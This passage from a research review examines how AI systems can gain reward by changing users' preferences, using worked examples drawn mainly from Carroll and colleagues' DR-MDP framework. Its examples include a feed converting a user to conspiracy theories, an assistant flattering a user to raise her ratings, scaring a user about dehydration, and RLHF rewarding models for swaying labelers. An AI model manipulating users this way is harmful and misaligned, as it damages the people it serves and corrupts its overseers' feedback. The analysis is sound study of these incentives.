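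Under real-time reward, the first day of influence scores −100, because Bob is still his natural self when the system first shows him the theories. Each of the other $H-1$ days scores +100, which gives

$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100H - 200.$$

This is greater than $10H$ when $H$ is above 200/90, or about 2.2. With a horizon of two days, leaving Bob alone wins by 20 to 0. With three days, influence wins by 100 to 30, and with ten days by 800 to 100. Mixed policies do no better from three days on. Each day the system waits before starting replaces a day worth 100 with one worth 10, and stopping early leaves it with an influenced Bob who resents being left alone. (One table in the paper's appendix lists this influence as optimal at every horizon. By the paper's own rewards, that is wrong for one and two days.)

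One might object that −100 is too small a penalty. If natural Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, his penalty for the first step should arguably reflect all the days that follow. For the system to do better by not influencing him, the penalty would have to exceed $90H - 100$, which is 800 for ten days and 8,900 for a hundred. Carroll and colleagues reply that this would let natural Bob vote strategically against his influenced self. If he may raise his numbers to get his way, so may influenced Bob, and the two could go on raising them forever. The paper defends the original values as numbers people might plausibly give if asked, in each frame of mind, to rate the system's actions.

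Real-time reward adds the two Bobs' numbers, which requires them to be in the same units, and their defence doesn't settle whether they are. Carroll and colleagues see this as a reason to distrust the objective, and anyone defending it has to explain why adding the numbers is justified.

### Could a single reward function do the same job?

The family of reward functions may look unnecessary, because rewards in an ordinary MDP can already depend on the state. We could make θ part of the state and write one reward function, $R(s, \theta, a)$.

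This works mathematically, but someone has to choose the function's values. Suppose Bob is already a believer and the system shows him more conspiracy theories. Natural Bob values this event at −100 and influenced Bob values it at +100, but the function can assign it only one value. Entering +100 amounts to choosing real-time reward, while entering −100 applies natural Bob's preferences to a day when Bob no longer holds them. The finished function contains the chosen number but doesn't show that there was a choice to make.

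Even the rule "use the current θ" is ambiguous, because a step begins with $\theta_t$ and ends with $\theta_{t+1}$, and the person may rate the step differently before and after. Carroll and colleagues conclude that putting θ in the state either selects real-time reward without an argument for it or leaves the objective open, as their own model, the DR-MDP, does. The DR-MDP has the advantage of keeping the competing evaluations explicit.

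The model also leaves out any evaluation of the change from one θ to another, because its reward functions score only states and actions. Natural Bob can object to an action that would convert him, but he can't separately object to *being converted*. Meta-preferences of the kind Russell proposes therefore enter only indirectly, through ratings of the actions that cause the change. Carroll and colleagues list this among the model's limitations.

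### Is there a true reward function underneath?

Another objection is that people's answers change but nothing important does. Each person may have one true reward function, which her changing evaluations reflect inaccurately. The two Bobs' evaluations would then differ only because of measurement error, like two readings from a faulty thermometer.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that such a function exists, but their main reply is that designers couldn't find it even if it did. Designers could try in two ways. They could collect ordinary, inconsistent feedback and correct it for human error, which would require an accurate model of how people err. Such a model is hard to write by hand, and Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann had already shown that designers can't in general infer both a person's biases and her reward function from behaviour alone. Or designers could put people in a position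 to give perfect feedback. The philosopher Roderick Firth described a suitable judge in 1952, an "ideal observer" who, among other things, knows everything, but designers have no way to give Bob the abilities of such an observer.

The DR-MDP therefore relies on a more modest definition. A person's reward function under θ is whatever the best available reward-learning method would produce if applied to her in her present state of mind. Reward functions defined this way clearly change, which Carroll and colleagues illustrate by imagining the method run on the same person twice, eighty years apart.

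A drawback of this definition is that what the method learns can change while the person's underlying preferences stay the same. The experiments in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) exploited this gap, using interfaces and training to change how people compared stretches of a machine's behaviour, with the aim of leaving their underlying reward functions unchanged. Trained participants came close to following whichever of two comparison rules the researchers wanted. A learning method that assumed the wrong rule could wrongly infer that what they valued had changed. So the reply to the objection is good practical advice, since designers have to work with what they can measure, but it makes the DR-MDP a theory of *measured* reward functions.

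### Beliefs, moods and noise

The remaining objection is that many apparent changes of preference are really changes of belief or mood. Bob's case looks like one, since he may still care about the same things but now believe there is a plot against them. Carroll and colleagues largely agree, and include beliefs and moods in θ only because current methods can't separate them from preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), however, models beliefs and preferences as separate variables.

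Moving Bob's beliefs out of θ and into the state helps, but the designers still have to choose an objective. If the objective rewards the system whenever Bob is pleased, the system can gain by deceiving him. To prevent that, the designers might judge each event as Bob would if he had correct beliefs. This seems sensible when he believes a conspiracy theory, but it means deciding that his actual evaluations don't always count, and somebody has to say which beliefs are correct.

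Noise is a more mundane problem, and researchers have measured it. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in characteristics such as life expectancy, dependants and time on the waiting list. The 404 people in the analysis completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, in shuffled order. On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated comparison 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the trade-offs were harder.

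Some participants seemed to settle on a simpler rule over the sessions, while others' answers varied without settling. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session, and models from sessions further apart agreed less. Although no AI system was trying to persuade the participants, a DR-MDP fitted to their answers would have a θ that changes within days.

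In principle, the definition of influence can handle variation that would have happened anyway, because that variation appears in both of the distributions it compares. In practice, a change in one person's answers before and after using the system is very little evidence of influence, so an experiment needs a control group that does not interact with the system. Even with a control group, a system that only tired people out would count as influencing θ.

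### What follows once somebody picks an objective

Suppose the designers have made their choice. Write $\xi$ for a complete history of states, actions and values of θ, and let $U(\xi)$ be the score that the chosen objective gives to that history. Carroll and colleagues prove that for any such $U$ there is an ordinary MDP with exactly the same optimal policies. The proof is a short construction:

1. Replace each state with the full record of everything that has happened so far, including every θ.
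2. Have each transition add the latest action, state and θ to the record.
3. Give a reward of zero at every step except the last, and there give $U(\xi)$.

Any policy then earns in the ordinary MDP exactly what $U$ gave it in the DR-MDP.

With a horizon of three days and two possible actions each day, Bob's example has eight possible histories. If $U$ is real-time reward, three days of conspiracy theories earn a final reward of 100 and three quiet days earn 30, so the system converts Bob. If $U$ uses natural Bob's judgement throughout, the final rewards are −300 and 30, so the system leaves him alone. The two MDPs have the same states, actions and transitions, and differ only in the final rewards that the designers supply.

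The theorem means that engineers don't need a new kind of algorithm to handle changing preferences. Standard methods work once the objective is in place, although the record can get very large, since Bob has about a million possible histories after only twenty days. For real-time reward, the system needs to keep only the current θ. The theorem doesn't help with choosing the objective, because the construction works equally well for a $U$ that respects Bob and for one that ruins him.

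### The personal trainer

Carroll and colleagues argue that, in general, even a clever $U$ can't find the right answer by examining how the problem's rewards and transitions fit together. To show this, they tell a second story about the same numbers.

Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which makes her energised, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. Tired Diana gives +10 to being left alone and −100 to a nudge. Energised Diana gives −100 to being left alone and +100 to a nudge, and she thinks the trainer should nudge her even when she is tired.

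Diana's problem has the same actions, transitions and rewards as Bob's, with "nudge" in place of "conspiracy theories". By real-time reward, constant nudging earns $100H - 200$ and comes out ahead from the third day. Yet many people who would side with natural Bob would side with energised Diana. An objective that depends only on the mathematics has to treat the two cases alike, so it can't both keep Bob from becoming a conspiracy theorist and get Diana off the couch. Carroll and colleagues call this *unidentifiability*, meaning that even if each case has a right answer, the formal structure may not be enough to determine it.

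They are less sure about Diana than this summary suggests. They assume the opposite verdicts only for the sake of argument, and they warn that nudging her may be paternalistic. In their table, they mark constant nudging as hard to assess and leaving her alone as roughly acceptable. The argument still holds, because it requires only one pair of cases with the same structure and different right answers. A reader who would leave Diana alone could instead consider a patient who resents her physiotherapist's reminders until she starts to recover.

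A better objection is that the model leaves out too much. Its four numbers don't reflect that conspiracy theories are mostly false, that exercise is mostly healthy, or that Diana may have installed the trainer herself for this purpose. Adding these facts would break the tie, and even separating beliefs from preferences would help. Carroll and colleagues accept that the description is incomplete but doubt that anyone can reliably elicit everything that matters. For example, once Bob is converted, he will report that the theories are true and that seeing them was good for him, and Diana, once energised, will say much the same about exercise. Someone other than the person whose mind has changed has to supply the fact that distinguishes the two cases, and the designers have to decide that it is relevant.

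Designers can do this by hand for a product with one purpose, such as a personal trainer, where they can decide how much nagging is acceptable. A general-purpose assistant or a social media feed will meet cases like Bob's and cases like Diana's among the same users, along with many that nobody thought of, and one objective has to cover them all. Better measurement of preferences won't solve this problem, because in both examples the model already assumes perfect knowledge of what each self wants.

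### Preferences that drift by themselves

Several recent methods for language models also let preferences change, but they assume that the machine doesn't cause the changes. In DR-MDP notation, the next θ depends on the present θ and on outside events, but not on the action $a_t$. Every policy then leads to the natural reward evolution, so the assumption rules out both influence and influence incentives.

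Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, give such a treatment of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a variant of RLHF that trains the language model on people's comparisons without building a separate reward model first. They add a date to every comparison and let the reward depend on it, so the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, t) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1, t) - r(x, y_2, t)\big).$$

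To fit the reward at the present time $T$, the method gives a comparison from time $t$ the weight $\gamma^{T-t-1}$, where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a comparison fifty steps older than the newest counts about 8% as much.

The labeler preferred blunt answers in 80% of comparisons in January and 20% in June, so ordinary fitting describes her as indifferent. Giving older comparisons less weight corrects this. If a comparison's weight halves each month, her January comparisons count 1/32 as much as her June ones, and the fitted probability that she prefers bluntness is about 22%.

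The method needs more data than fitting a fixed reward does. Son and colleagues prove an upper bound on its loss that, for a given total drift, shrinks with the number of comparisons $n$ as $n^{-1/4}$. Halving this bound takes sixteen times as much data, compared with four times for the standard bounds that assume a fixed reward. They tested the method on the language model Llama 2, with survey answers that moved gradually from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. It predicted the final preferences more than 60% of the time, compared with around 55% for methods that ignore dates. Its advantage reached up to 20 percentage points when preferences changed suddenly and recently. The researchers produced all this drift by relabelling data, and the model being trained never talked to anyone whose views it could affect.

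Discounting all old evidence throws away useful information if only some preferences have changed. A user who used to want short answers and now wants long ones presumably still wants true ones. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, built a small program that chooses among answers from 21 language models and learns from each user's ratings. After a surprisingly bad prediction, it lowers its confidence only about the kind of answer it got wrong. The experimenters tested it on data from 1,500 people and artificially changed some users' preferences. It scored 4 points higher than a program that always picked the answer it currently rated highest. A model that had stopped learning before the change did worse than picking answers at random.

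*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that if preferences switch even once, at a time the agent can't foresee, an agent that never uses feedback on its actions makes a number of errors proportional to the length of the interaction. If the user's requests are unambiguous, an agent that corrects itself after its first error makes a number of errors proportional only to the number of switches. The proof assumes that the agent's actions don't affect when preferences switch.

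These are good solutions when preferences change for outside reasons, but they could make matters worse when the system causes the change. Suppose a feed has turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist and then retrains on his ratings, giving the newest ones the most weight. His old ratings, which are the only evidence that he didn't want this, count for less every day. The method would adapt quickly and accurately to the preferences the feed produced in him, and this would count as success by its own measure. Giving priority to recent preferences is a choice of objective, and Son and colleagues say that they treat present preferences as the most important.

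### When the system is one cause among several

Research on recommender systems has long included the effect of a system's actions on preferences, which is missing from assistance games and RLHF. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) represents the user's tastes as a list of numbers that each recommended item updates. The update rule includes biased assimilation, the tendency to absorb more readily what one already leans towards. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) uses a simpler rule, in which tastes shift towards whatever the system recommends, and examines whether the user changes faster than the algorithm learns about her. If she does, the algorithm's own recommendations keep changing the tastes it is trying to learn. Both models assume that recommendations influence tastes and work out the consequences, so they can't show how strongly real people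 respond.

Outside causes and the system's own effect can also appear in one equation. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, represent a person's values as a point $V$ that moves a little at every step. Some of the movement is random exploration and some is a pull towards the values of her neighbours. A third part is learning from experience, which draws her towards the values $E$ that best suit her circumstances at a rate $w$. The fourth part comes from her AI assistant:

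$$\Delta V_{\text{AI}} = \alpha (M - V),$$

where $M$ is the assistant's model of her values and α is the strength of its pull. The assistant updates $M$ towards $V$ at a rate λ, so $M$ always describes her as she was a little earlier. Setting α to zero gives the natural evolution, with all the drift and none of the influence.

Suppose her circumstances change at a steady speed $v$. Leaving out the neighbours and the random part, Tomašev and colleagues show that she ends up trailing behind $E$ by a distance of

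$$\frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right).$$

Without the assistant, the lag is $v/w$. With the default settings, where α and λ are both 0.1, the assistant doubles it. In simulations of a thousand people, people also took longer to adjust to a sudden change in circumstances when the assistant's pull was stronger. The assistant gets no reward for slowing anyone down. It influences people because it acts on a slightly outdated model of them, so a system can influence preferences without the kind of incentive that worries Russell.

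Whether the lag does harm depends on whether $E$ is worth following. If a person's circumstances were drawing her towards cruelty or despair, an assistant that held her to her earlier values might help her. Whether or not $E$ is worth following, the steady-state distance between the person's values and the assistant's model of them is $v/\lambda$ for any $\alpha$. A developer who checked only how well the assistant understood its user would therefore get the same result from an assistant that had no effect on her and from one that had doubled her lag.

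## Whose preferences should count, those of the earlier or the later self?

Carroll and colleagues use an example to introduce the choice that the DR-MDP leaves to designers. Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. When she then tells it to forget all that and order her some fast food, the assistant can either refuse, as she first asked, or place the order, as she asks now. Worse still, an assistant trained for her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than nagging, and support her bad diet until she is content with it. She would then be grateful, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

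### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ in whose judgement counts. In the table, $R_\theta(t)$ is the reward that a person with reward parameter θ assigns to what happens at step $t$, and the sums run over all steps up to the horizon $H$. The last column gives the result for Bob, who starts as his natural self but whom the system can turn into a conspiracy theorist.

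| Objective | What the system maximises, on average | Whose judgement counts | What happens to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t)$ | At each step, the person as she is then | Conversion, from a horizon of three days |
| Final reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}(t)$ | The person at the end, about every step | Conversion at any horizon |
| Initial reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(t)$ | The person at the start, about every step | The system leaves him alone |
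| Natural shifts reward | $\sum_t \sum_\theta \mathbb{P}(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(t)$ | At each step, the person she would have been without the system | The system leaves him alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t)$, using only policies that do not influence her | At each step, the person as she is then | The system leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | $R_{\theta_t}(t)$, for the present step only | The person now, about now | The system leaves him alone |
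| Privileged reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta^*}(t)$ | One version of her, $\theta^*$, that the designers pick | Depends on which Bob they pick |
| ParetoUD | No single sum | Every version of her that the system could bring about | The system leaves him alone |

Most of these objectives protect Bob, but he is an easy case. Most readers trust his earlier self over his later one, so any rule that favours the earlier self looks wise. In other examples, the earlier self is not the one that most readers trust.

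### Letting the changed person judge

Real-time reward is appealing because the person living through a moment seems to be the right one to rate it. Recommender systems that learn from clicks use something similar, as does TAMER, a method in which a person rates a robot's behaviour while watching it act. Bob's case is one way real-time reward can fail. Carroll and colleagues give a stranger example, in which a person's preferences agree at every moment but maximizing real-time reward still goes against them.

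Suppose an assistant can flatter a user, which puts her in a generous mood. The flattery is added here for illustration, but the numbers are from the paper. In her ordinary mood, she rates a step 5 without flattery and 0 with it. In the generous mood, she rates them 25 and 20. She prefers no flattery in both moods, by the same margin of 5. Over ten steps, an assistant that never flatters her earns 50, while one that flatters her on the first nine steps but not the tenth earns $0 + 8 \times 20 + 25 = 185$.

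A defender of real-time reward could reply that a good mood is worth having. Carroll and colleagues think that if she valued it that much, her ratings should already reflect it, and that the system should respect a judgment all her selves share. This seems right to me if the ratings are reliable. The assistant's gain comes entirely from comparing ratings she gave in different moods.

Final reward reflects a different intuition, that people often understand events better when they look back. A child may hate piano lessons and be grateful for them at thirty. However, final reward ignores what she thought before the end. With a horizon of one day, a system that shows Bob conspiracy theories makes him a believer by evening, and he gives the day 100. If it leaves him alone, he gives it 10. Under real-time reward, the system at least loses 100 on the first day because natural Bob objects. Under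 final reward it loses nothing, and in effect it chooses the preferences used to evaluate it.

### Lock-in

Using initial reward seems to remove the system's incentive to change a person's preferences, because it ignores their later ones. It also matches a common plan for building aligned systems, in which developers first learn a person's reward function and then train a system to maximise it. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from a person's behaviour, fits this plan too if demonstrating a task doesn't change the person's preferences.

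Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot for a user called Charlie. Its developers fit a reward model to Charlie's present preferences, then train the chatbot over long simulated conversations to score well by that model. If Charlie initially approves of some unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will probably encourage them, even if he would have come to question them without it. Training it to score higher would then make him less likely to get better.

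This is *lock-in*, a term from a debate about whether advanced AI could fix the values of a whole society. Carroll and colleagues apply it to one person whom a system keeps "unnaturally" in one frame of mind. Updating the reward model from time to time may not help, because after months with the chatbot Charlie may repeat the preferences he started with. Bob's case has the same problem when he starts as a believer. If he somehow lost his faith in the theories, a system that maximised initial reward would try to restore it.

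Lock-in can also involve obstruction. Carroll and colleagues describe a version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which a human and a robot make soup together. The human can put onions in pots or carry plates of soup to the counter, and she comes to enjoy whichever she does. Her θ is 0 if she cares only about plates and 1 if she cares only about onions, and each onion she delivers moves it halfway to 1. If she starts at 0 and puts an onion in a pot to help the team's score, her θ rises to 1/2 and she starts wanting to work with onions, which her original preferences don't favour. A robot that maximises initial reward therefore has a reason to stand in front of the pot. A robot that maximises real-time reward would block the plates until she took up onions, since each soup needs three onions and only one plate. These are thought experiments about what would be optimal, and nobody trained a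 robot to do either.

### The reluctant poet

Optimizing initial reward can also fail in the opposite way, by pushing people away from the preferences it is meant to serve. Carroll and colleagues show this with a story adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He does nothing about it, though his AI assistant could motivate him. If he became a poet, he would hate the life. An assistant that maximises reward by Derek's initial preferences will get him to write and keep him writing for as long as it can. He will then rate every step −10, but the assistant's objective doesn't count those ratings. So the assistant has an incentive to influence Derek (an influence incentive), and this leads him away from the preferences it optimises for. Carroll and colleagues point out that lowering the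 −10 can make such an example as bad as one likes.

This happens because a person may be unable to reach the outcome she most wants unless her preferences change. In another of their examples, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so the assistant can only get him to drink two by making him aim for three, which it does by frightening him about dehydration. He now drinks the ideal amount by his old preferences, but he is anxious and still short of his new target. Judged by his new preferences, he scores −5 a day, down from −1 at the start.

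Final reward serves Derek no better. The best policy under it is to keep him writing until the last step and then have him stop, so that he longs for a poet's life again and approves of the whole period in retrospect.

It isn't obvious that the assistant wrongs Derek, because he never expected poetry to make him happy. Plenty of artists knowingly choose an unhappy life, and a friend who helped one of them start would have done nothing terrible. Carroll and colleagues label the policy undesirable but say that readers may object to their labels. The stronger complaint is that the assistant keeps pushing after Derek has tried the life and wants to stop, and that under initial reward nothing he learns from trying it can count.

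### What the person would have become anyway

*Natural shifts reward* is meant to prevent lock-in by using the preferences the person would have had at each moment without the system. If Charlie would have begun to doubt his habits in March without the chatbot, then from March on the chatbot has to satisfy the preferences he would have had with those doubts. Some of the same researchers had used a similar approach in earlier work on recommender systems.

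Using natural preferences rules out helping anyone to develop faster or better than they would alone. The results also depend on when the system makes its plans. Suppose Bob starts as a believer. Without the system he would be his natural self from the second day, so the best plan is to show him theories on the first day, when the believer's judgement counts, and then leave him alone. But if the system makes a new plan every morning, starting from Bob as he is that morning, it shows him theories every day and he stays a believer. Natural preferences also don't help Derek, who would go on longing to be a poet without the assistant. His natural preferences are the same as his initial ones, so the assistant pushes him just as hard.

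*Constrained real-time reward*, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, allows only policies that leave the person's preferences to develop as they would have without the system. Among these, the system picks the one with the highest real-time reward. In most of their examples, the only policy left is to do nothing. A maths tutor under this constraint could not get a pupil to enjoy maths.

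*Myopic reward* counts only the present step, on the theory that a system can't gain from shaping a future it ignores. Carroll and colleagues classify most deployed recommender systems as myopic. A myopic system would never start to convert natural Bob, but if Bob already believed the theories, it would keep showing them to him. It also has an incentive to show clickbait, which earns an immediate click but leaves the reader disillusioned afterwards.

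With *privileged reward*, designers pick one version of the person and serve that version throughout. The best-known proposal of this kind is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" from 2004, which would follow what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Methods that try to correct people's feedback for cognitive biases take a similar but more modest approach. Carroll and colleagues accept this objective if the designers pick well, but they see no general way to do so, and picking Derek's ambitious self would still make him miserable.

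### Which objective does RLHF pursue?

Carroll and colleagues liken the standard RLHF of Ouyang and colleagues to both final reward and myopic reward. Which comparison fits depends on what counts as one step.

If a step is one token (a word or part of a word), each answer is a long series of actions. The labeler judges the answer after reading all of it, in whatever state of mind it has left her, so RLHF resembles final reward. Flattery in the opening lines or an authoritative tone may affect how she judges the rest, and training reinforces whatever raises her rating. If a step is one turn of a conversation, the whole answer is a single action. Standard training counts only the reward for that answer, so in this case RLHF resembles myopic reward.

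These descriptions are compatible because this kind of training can reward a model for swaying the reader within an answer, but doesn't reward it for preparing her for the next one.

The comparison with final reward relies on some idealised assumptions. Carroll and colleagues assume that the labeler starts reading each answer in the same state of mind, unaffected by the previous answer. They also assume she scores each answer from the state of mind it produces, then picks the one with the higher score. They admit that it stretches the idea of preference change to say each new token may alter what she wants.

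Matching training methods to the objectives in general takes three more assumptions:

- The information available to the system reveals the state of mind of whoever gives the feedback.
- Different people's minds change in the same way in the same circumstances.
- The training data cover the people and situations that the system will meet later.

A recommender system comes closest to satisfying the first assumption, because a user's clicks and likes reveal a lot about her. The assumption fails for a hired labeler who judges a conversation between a model and someone else, since the transcript contains nothing about the labeler. In that case the model's incentive is to influence the labeler. Experiments would have to test whether the same tricks also work on users.

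When the assumptions fail, the reward model blends the judgements of many people in many moods. Carroll and colleagues describe the result as a privileged reward whose $\theta^*$ nobody chose and perhaps nobody has. They cite a proof that, under weaker assumptions, RLHF combines different users' preferences as the Borda count does. The Borda count is a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival a voter ranks below it. It has many known problems, and there is little reason to think that an accidental blend strikes the right balance between someone's earlier and later selves. So it is probably charitable to say that current practice matches final or myopic reward.

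Small changes in how developers collect feedback would change the objective. If users rated each message as it arrived and developers trained the model to maximise the total over a conversation, the objective would be something like real-time reward. A single rating at the end of the conversation would make it final reward. Interviewing the user first and then training on long simulated conversations would make it initial reward. A product team that decides when to show the thumbs-up button therefore also decides which self the model will serve, probably without realising it.

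### Philosophers on choosing for changing selves

People face this problem even without AI. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) says he struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt a child, partly because becoming a parent might change what he valued. He also describes the case of Aneri, who values conformity only a little more than self-direction and would find police work frustrating now. If she joined the police, she would probably come to value conformity more, and the job would then suit her slightly better than the alternative suits her today. In another case, Cheragh wants to write a novel, but writing it would raise her literary standards above the level of the novel and make her wish she hadn't bothered, while if she doesn't write it, she will wish she had.

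Parfit approaches such cases by comparing two theories of what a person has reason to do. On one version of the *Self-interest Theory*, I have most reason to do what will best fulfil all the desires I have over my life. On the simplest version of the *Present-aim Theory*, I have most reason to do what will best fulfil the desires I have now. Parfit argues that the Self-interest Theory is an unstable compromise. Its defenders say that I can rationally ignore desires that aren't mine. But "now" refers to a time just as "I" refers to a person, so they should also accept that I can now rationally ignore desires I don't have now. If they insist on neutrality between times, one can ask why they don't also insist on neutrality between people, which would leave no special place for self-interest.

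It follows that a person can lose a reason to act when their aims change. Pettigrew's Blandine wanted for years to play in a band, then lost all interest and decided to study physics. If friends now invite her to join their band, then on Parfit's view her old ambition gives her no reason to accept. In *Past Desires and the Dead*, Luper describes this as the thesis that we have no reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about, and doubts Parfit's case for it.

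Carroll and colleagues find the Present-aim Theory roughly equivalent to initial reward, perhaps with a system that replans as the person's desires change. An assistant that replanned in this way would push Derek into poetry but stop once he hated it. Replanning removes one kind of lock-in, but it also removes some protection, because Bob's old objection would no longer count after his conversion. Parfit's argument still doesn't justify converting him. It concerns what Bob has reason to do, and when someone sets out to convert him, his present aims are still against it.

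Pettigrew wants all the selves to have a say. Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, describes treating himself as a collective of selves with different values. His proposal is to use a weighted average of their utilities, with weights for past, present and future selves. We can try a simple version on Bob. Give natural Bob the weight $w$ and influenced Bob the rest. A day of conspiracy theories is then worth

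$$-100w + 100(1-w) = 100 - 200w,$$

and a quiet day is worth

$$10w - 100(1-w) = 110w - 100.$$

The quiet day has the higher average if $w$ is above 200/310, or about 65%. If influenced Bob expressed his preferences twice as strongly, natural Bob's weight would have to be above about 78%. The average therefore depends on the weights and on a common scale for the two Bobs' preferences. Pettigrew devotes a chapter to whether such comparisons between selves are possible.

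Carroll and colleagues think this theory makes real progress, but they see problems in using it for a long series of decisions, because the plans may contradict one another if the weights change at each decision. They also ask whether natural Bob's numbers might already include his concern for the happiness of a future, deluded Bob, in which case the weights would count that concern twice.

Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, considers someone who will prefer being single if she marries and prefer being married if she doesn't. He concludes, among other things, that when judging a possible life prudentially, we should ignore the feelings we would have about it if we didn't lead it. This is attractive in the marriage case. Applied to Bob without further restriction, it would discard natural Bob's horror at the believer's life, which natural Bob never leads, and leave only the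 believer's approval. Carroll and colleagues object that Bykvist's approach requires us to trust the judgement of future selves, which is doubtful when someone may have tampered with it.

L. A. Paul is more pessimistic about whether such choices can be rational. In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, she calls an experience *personally transformative* if it changes a person's values. According to Carroll and colleagues, she argues that there is no rational basis for choosing such an experience, because the choice will replace the values used to make it. She also objects, in a debate covered in a chapter of Pettigrew's book, that people may not know enough about how they will value the experience. A DR-MDP avoids this second problem by assuming that the analyst knows every self's reward function, but it does not solve the first.

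Paul's idea also bears on *nudges*, which steer people's choices without forbidding any option. A popular test treats a nudge as legitimate if people think, by their own standards, that it made them better off. Paul and Cass Sunstein worried that people may approve afterwards only because the nudge changed their values. In response, as Carroll and colleagues report, Pettigrew proposes replacing the test with one that requires a person to judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. Bob's conversion fails this test because he objects to it beforehand.

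### A veto for every self

Carroll and colleagues' last objective, ParetoUD, extends the before-and-after test to every self that the system could bring about. Let $EU_\theta(\pi)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect if the person with parameter θ scores every step. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* (UD) if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta,$$

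which means that no version of the person would rather the system had done nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that is *Pareto efficient*: no other passing policy is better for one self and at least as good for all the rest. The condition comes from game theory, where a deal is individually rational if nobody in it would do better by walking away.

Each day of conspiracy theories lowers natural Bob's total by 110 and raises influenced Bob's by 200. Real-time reward allows a large enough gain to one self to make up for a loss to the other, but ParetoUD does not, so the only policy it permits is inaction. An advantage of ParetoUD is that the two Bobs' numbers don't have to be on the same scale, because the system only compares each self's score with that self's score under inaction.

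Kanwal and Tran object that this makes alignment trivial. Inaction always counts as unambiguously desirable, so they expect ParetoUD to recommend it in many real situations. They conclude that a criterion every self can accept also needs an account of which changes are improvements.

Strictly speaking, this goes a little too far. Inaction always passes the desirability test, but it is not Pareto efficient if another policy is better for one self and worse for none. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor would welcome either career, the cook prefers cooking and the teacher prefers teaching, but all three selves rank staying undecided last. ParetoUD therefore requires the system to encourage one of the two careers, and allows either.

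The objection is hard to dispute as a practical forecast, and Carroll and colleagues concede most of it. They say the objective is probably too conservative for practical use and call this conservatism its main drawback. They give ParetoUD's answer for six small examples, and in four of them it is inaction. They add that when no action passes the test, designers might ask whether to build the system at all, which is a fair point about a conspiracy feed but less convincing about a personal trainer.

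The problem probably gets worse as systems become more capable. The set Θ contains every state of mind the system could produce, including ones it never will. If a system can turn its user into a fanatic, the fanatic has a veto over what the system does for her while she is sane. A more persuasive system could produce more such selves, each with a veto, so ParetoUD would leave it fewer useful things to do.

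Unanimity doesn't guarantee a good result either. In one of the two examples where ParetoUD recommends action, it recommends frightening the man who drinks too little water. His ratings cover how far he falls short of his target and how anxious he is, but not whether he minds an assistant scaring him. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess.

Kanwal and Tran suggest maximising an estimate of the person's well-being within limits on how the system may change her. They propose five such limits:

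- *Inner coherence*: the system should not set her short-term wants, goals, identity and values too much against one another.
- *Reflective endorsement*: looking back at the end, she should not be too dissatisfied with what happened.
- *Bounded influence*: her preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under a baseline, which for a teaching system might be a human tutor.
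- *Epistemic integrity*: on average, the factual beliefs behind her preferences should not become less accurate.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Reflective endorsement alone would repeat the mistake of final reward, because Bob is satisfied once he has been converted. The formula for bounded influence also has a gap, because it measures the distance between the *average* preferences under the system and under the baseline. If a system has an even chance of pushing the person who values paperclips and staples equally, at θ = 0.5, to 0 or to 1, the average is still 0.5. The measured influence is therefore zero, although she is certain to end up at an extreme. The DR-MDP's definition of influence compares whole distributions, so it would detect this change.

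Unlike any of the eight objectives, epistemic integrity can distinguish Bob's case from that of Diana and her AI personal trainer, which has the same numbers. Conspiracy theories make Bob's beliefs less accurate, but a nudge to go for a run needn't make Diana's less accurate, so this limit would block the conspiracy theories and allow the nudge. Someone still has to decide which beliefs are false, so Kanwal and Tran apply the limit only to factual errors, not moral disagreements, and advise caution where the evidence is limited.

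## Can a system be designed so that it gains nothing by changing people?

Choosing whose preferences should count is an ethical decision, and designers may never agree on it. Some researchers have therefore tried to avoid deciding which changes in a person are good by building a system that earns no extra reward for causing any. This is different from rewarding a system for keeping people as they are. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a system with no reason to change people's preferences still lets them change "naturally", for example because of good arguments. A system with a reason to preserve those preferences might try to prevent such changes.

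To keep a system from gaining anything by changing people, researchers have tried shortening its planning horizon, protecting the process through which it learns what people want, scoring its plans as if they could not change people's preferences, and predicting preference shifts and penalising them.

### Shortening the horizon

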